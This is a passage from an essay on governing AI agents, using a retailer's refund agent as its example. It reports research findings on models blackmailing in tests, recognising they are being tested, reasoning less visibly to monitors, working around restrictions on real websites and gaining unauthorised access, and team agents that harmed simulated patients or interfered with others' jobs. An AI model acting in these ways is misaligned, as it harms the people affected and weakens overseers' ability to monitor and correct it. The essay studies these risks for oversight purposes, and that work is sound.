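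In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

This is good evidence that teaching reasons works better than teaching actions alone, at least for these models. It is weaker evidence about the refund agent, because offering less to someone who seems confused is less obviously wrong than blackmail and also serves the retailer's stated goal. The retailer could explain in its instructions why confused customers deserve equal treatment, but the experiments were about training, so they do not show whether reasons in a prompt have the same effect.

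Giving an agent a brand name may make it less safe. In a test involving the sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved significantly worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model was drifting away from the character its safety training had shaped. Newer models may not do this, but a retailer should test its agent under the name customers will see.

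Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was less encouraging, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that generalise better than the obvious ones, but they acknowledge that they used a finite set of tests, mostly smaller models, and one company's training methods. A retailer cannot assume from either account that a model that refuses to blackmail anyone will also be fair with vouchers.

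### Can anyone tell whether it worked?

A model can pass a test for the wrong reason. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it had realised that it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues also report that its blackmail rate was near zero after training on dilemmas similar to the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. They caution that the later model's score of 0% is no guarantee either.

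Reading a model's written reasoning can help people monitor it, but this may be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These methods require access to the model's internals, which a retailer that rents a closed model does not have.

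Models have also surprised developers outside the tests. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has separately assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

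The developer did not foresee these actions, even though it knows more about its models than any customer does. OpenAI's Spec now addresses a related risk. Mowshowitz notes that it requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

### When nobody in a team owns the problem

The evidence so far concerns one model acting alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether good behaviour survives when several copies of a model work together. Using five Claude models, they compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, and ran most versions of each software task about 30 times.

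In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The test set contained 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

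Teams usually made worse choices for the patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means 16 or 17 more deaths among the 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A retailer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability, or from how the same model's team did on a different task.

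The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Each programmer agent did its own part, but teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, notice the harm, or try to fix it once they had noticed. On average across the models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team. The difference fell to four points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had taken these three steps. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker in the news task, where it held consistently for only one model.

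Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and requiring agents to report safety concerns to the project manager. The best results came when the project manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and one agent was responsible for the system's safety, with the power to change any part of it. In separate tests on consulting proposals, an independent "ethics lead" had a similar effect with Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

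The study covers only Claude models, and its measure of success involves a choice of values. It treats the single agent's trade-off between lives and money as the right one. Few would object to this for sepsis, but in the consulting tests a Claude model graded the ethics of each proposal against Claude's own constitution. A team that moved closer to that standard became more like Claude, which is an improvement only if the standard is good.

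For a retailer, the finding conflicts with Singapore's security advice to prefer several narrow agents to one powerful one. If one agent reads complaints, another sets the offer and a third sends it, possibly none of them will detect that confused customers get less. The safety lead in the experiment was effective partly because it had broad powers, but those powers would also make it an attractive target for attackers. A lead that could see everything and stop payments, but not make them, might be a reasonable compromise, although Srinivasan and colleagues did not test one.

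### When each person has their own agent

Customers may soon send their own agents to claim refunds or compete for the last replacement kettles. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied settings like this, where agents serve different people but draw on one limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated environments and compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each person had a separate agent. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, usually with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement.

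The coordinator did better in every environment. The table shows the results for two Claude models when the separate agents could send each other messages:

| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
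| Software release queue | Value of released changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips in which one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read it when it ordered. When the software blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of previously failed cases, compared with 46% when the researchers reran those cases without the block.

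In the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised Opus 5's success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's. In the computing budget environment, a team lead helped. The results therefore don't show that separate agents have to do worse, but each environment needed a different fix.

These scores also leave out a privacy risk. A coordinator receives everyone's requests in one place, so it may have access to one customer's medication details while serving another.

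A good group result can also hide bad treatment of individuals. In the study's computing environment, agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a buyer who compared only the total value of finished work would count the interference as a strength. Another language model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

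### What checks on one agent or one action miss

Most of the governance frameworks for agents assess a single agent or a single action, as the World Economic Forum's playbook and COMPASS do.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) demonstrates the limits of this approach. Agents in groups of nine each received a number and decided whether to request an option called A. In one version, everyone in a group got the same number. In the other, the researchers distributed the same numbers so that members of a group got different ones. Agents running on a model called Sol chose A 160 times out of 216 in the first version and 158 in the second, so checking them one at a time would have shown almost no difference. Yet no group in the first version completed all eight of its jobs, while nine groups in the second did.

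The voucher case has the same structure even with one agent. A €10 goodwill offer is acceptable by itself, so checking each offer separately gives no reason to block it. The unfairness appears only when someone compares offers across customers.

The retailer could easily make that comparison by writing 50 pairs of complaints with identical facts, one confident and one muddled in each pair, and checking whether the offers differ. Because the agent might recognise a test, the retailer should also compare offers to real customers with similar claims. If the average offers were close to €40 and €10, a few dozen cases would be enough to show the difference. But the retailer has to decide beforehand that a customer's confusion shouldn't affect the offer, because a manager who sees the difference as ordinary bargaining would change nothing.

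### Is accountability enough?

Some would leave the model's character out of governance altogether. A shop manages its clerks without examining their character, by setting rules, checking results and dismissing those who cheat customers. Customers can also complain or sue. On this view, the retailer is responsible for its agent whatever happens inside the model, and discussing the model's dispositions mostly gives the retailer something else to blame. Human approval of important actions, as in Singapore's framework, and regular audits would catch bad behaviour regardless of its cause.

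This view has several strengths. Evidence about agents' dispositions is still poor, and Anthropic itself calls the success of alignment research enormously challenging to measure. Comparing offers would reveal the voucher problem even if no one could explain why the agent behaves as it does. Accountability also covers cases in which the model does exactly what a greedy manager wants, which making the agent perfectly faithful would not prevent.

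But accountability works only if someone notices the harm and has a reason to act. Confused customers are the least likely to complain, and the retailer gains €9,000 from their silence. A clerk who approves each offer sees only one polite message at a time. The comparison with clerks is also weak because a model's hidden flaw reaches every company that uses the model, whereas a dishonest clerk affects only the customers at one counter. An audit at one retailer reveals little about what the model will do with different tools. Anthropic was plainly accountable when Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, but that did not prevent the actions.

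The amount of evidence a company needs about its model should depend on what the agent can do. The refund agent has a few tools and a payment limit, and most of its mistakes can be fixed, so auditing its results and giving customers a way to reach a person can provide most of the protection needed. An agent that can browse freely, write software or control other agents will face situations that nobody tested, and some of its actions will be irreversible by the time a reviewer sees them. In those cases, the only protection may be how the model tends to behave when its instructions don't cover the situation.

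The case will also probably get stronger as models improve. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

A retailer can't produce this evidence alone. It could ask the developer for results from tests that the model had not trained on, an assessment of whether the model recognised those tests, and a list of incidents in real use. Independent evaluators could check the answers, and automated auditing tools such as Petri, which measures failures like deception and flattery, make some of this work cheaper. But the retailer would learn more about the goodwill payments by comparing its own offers, as long as the results go to someone whose budget does not benefit from the vouchers.
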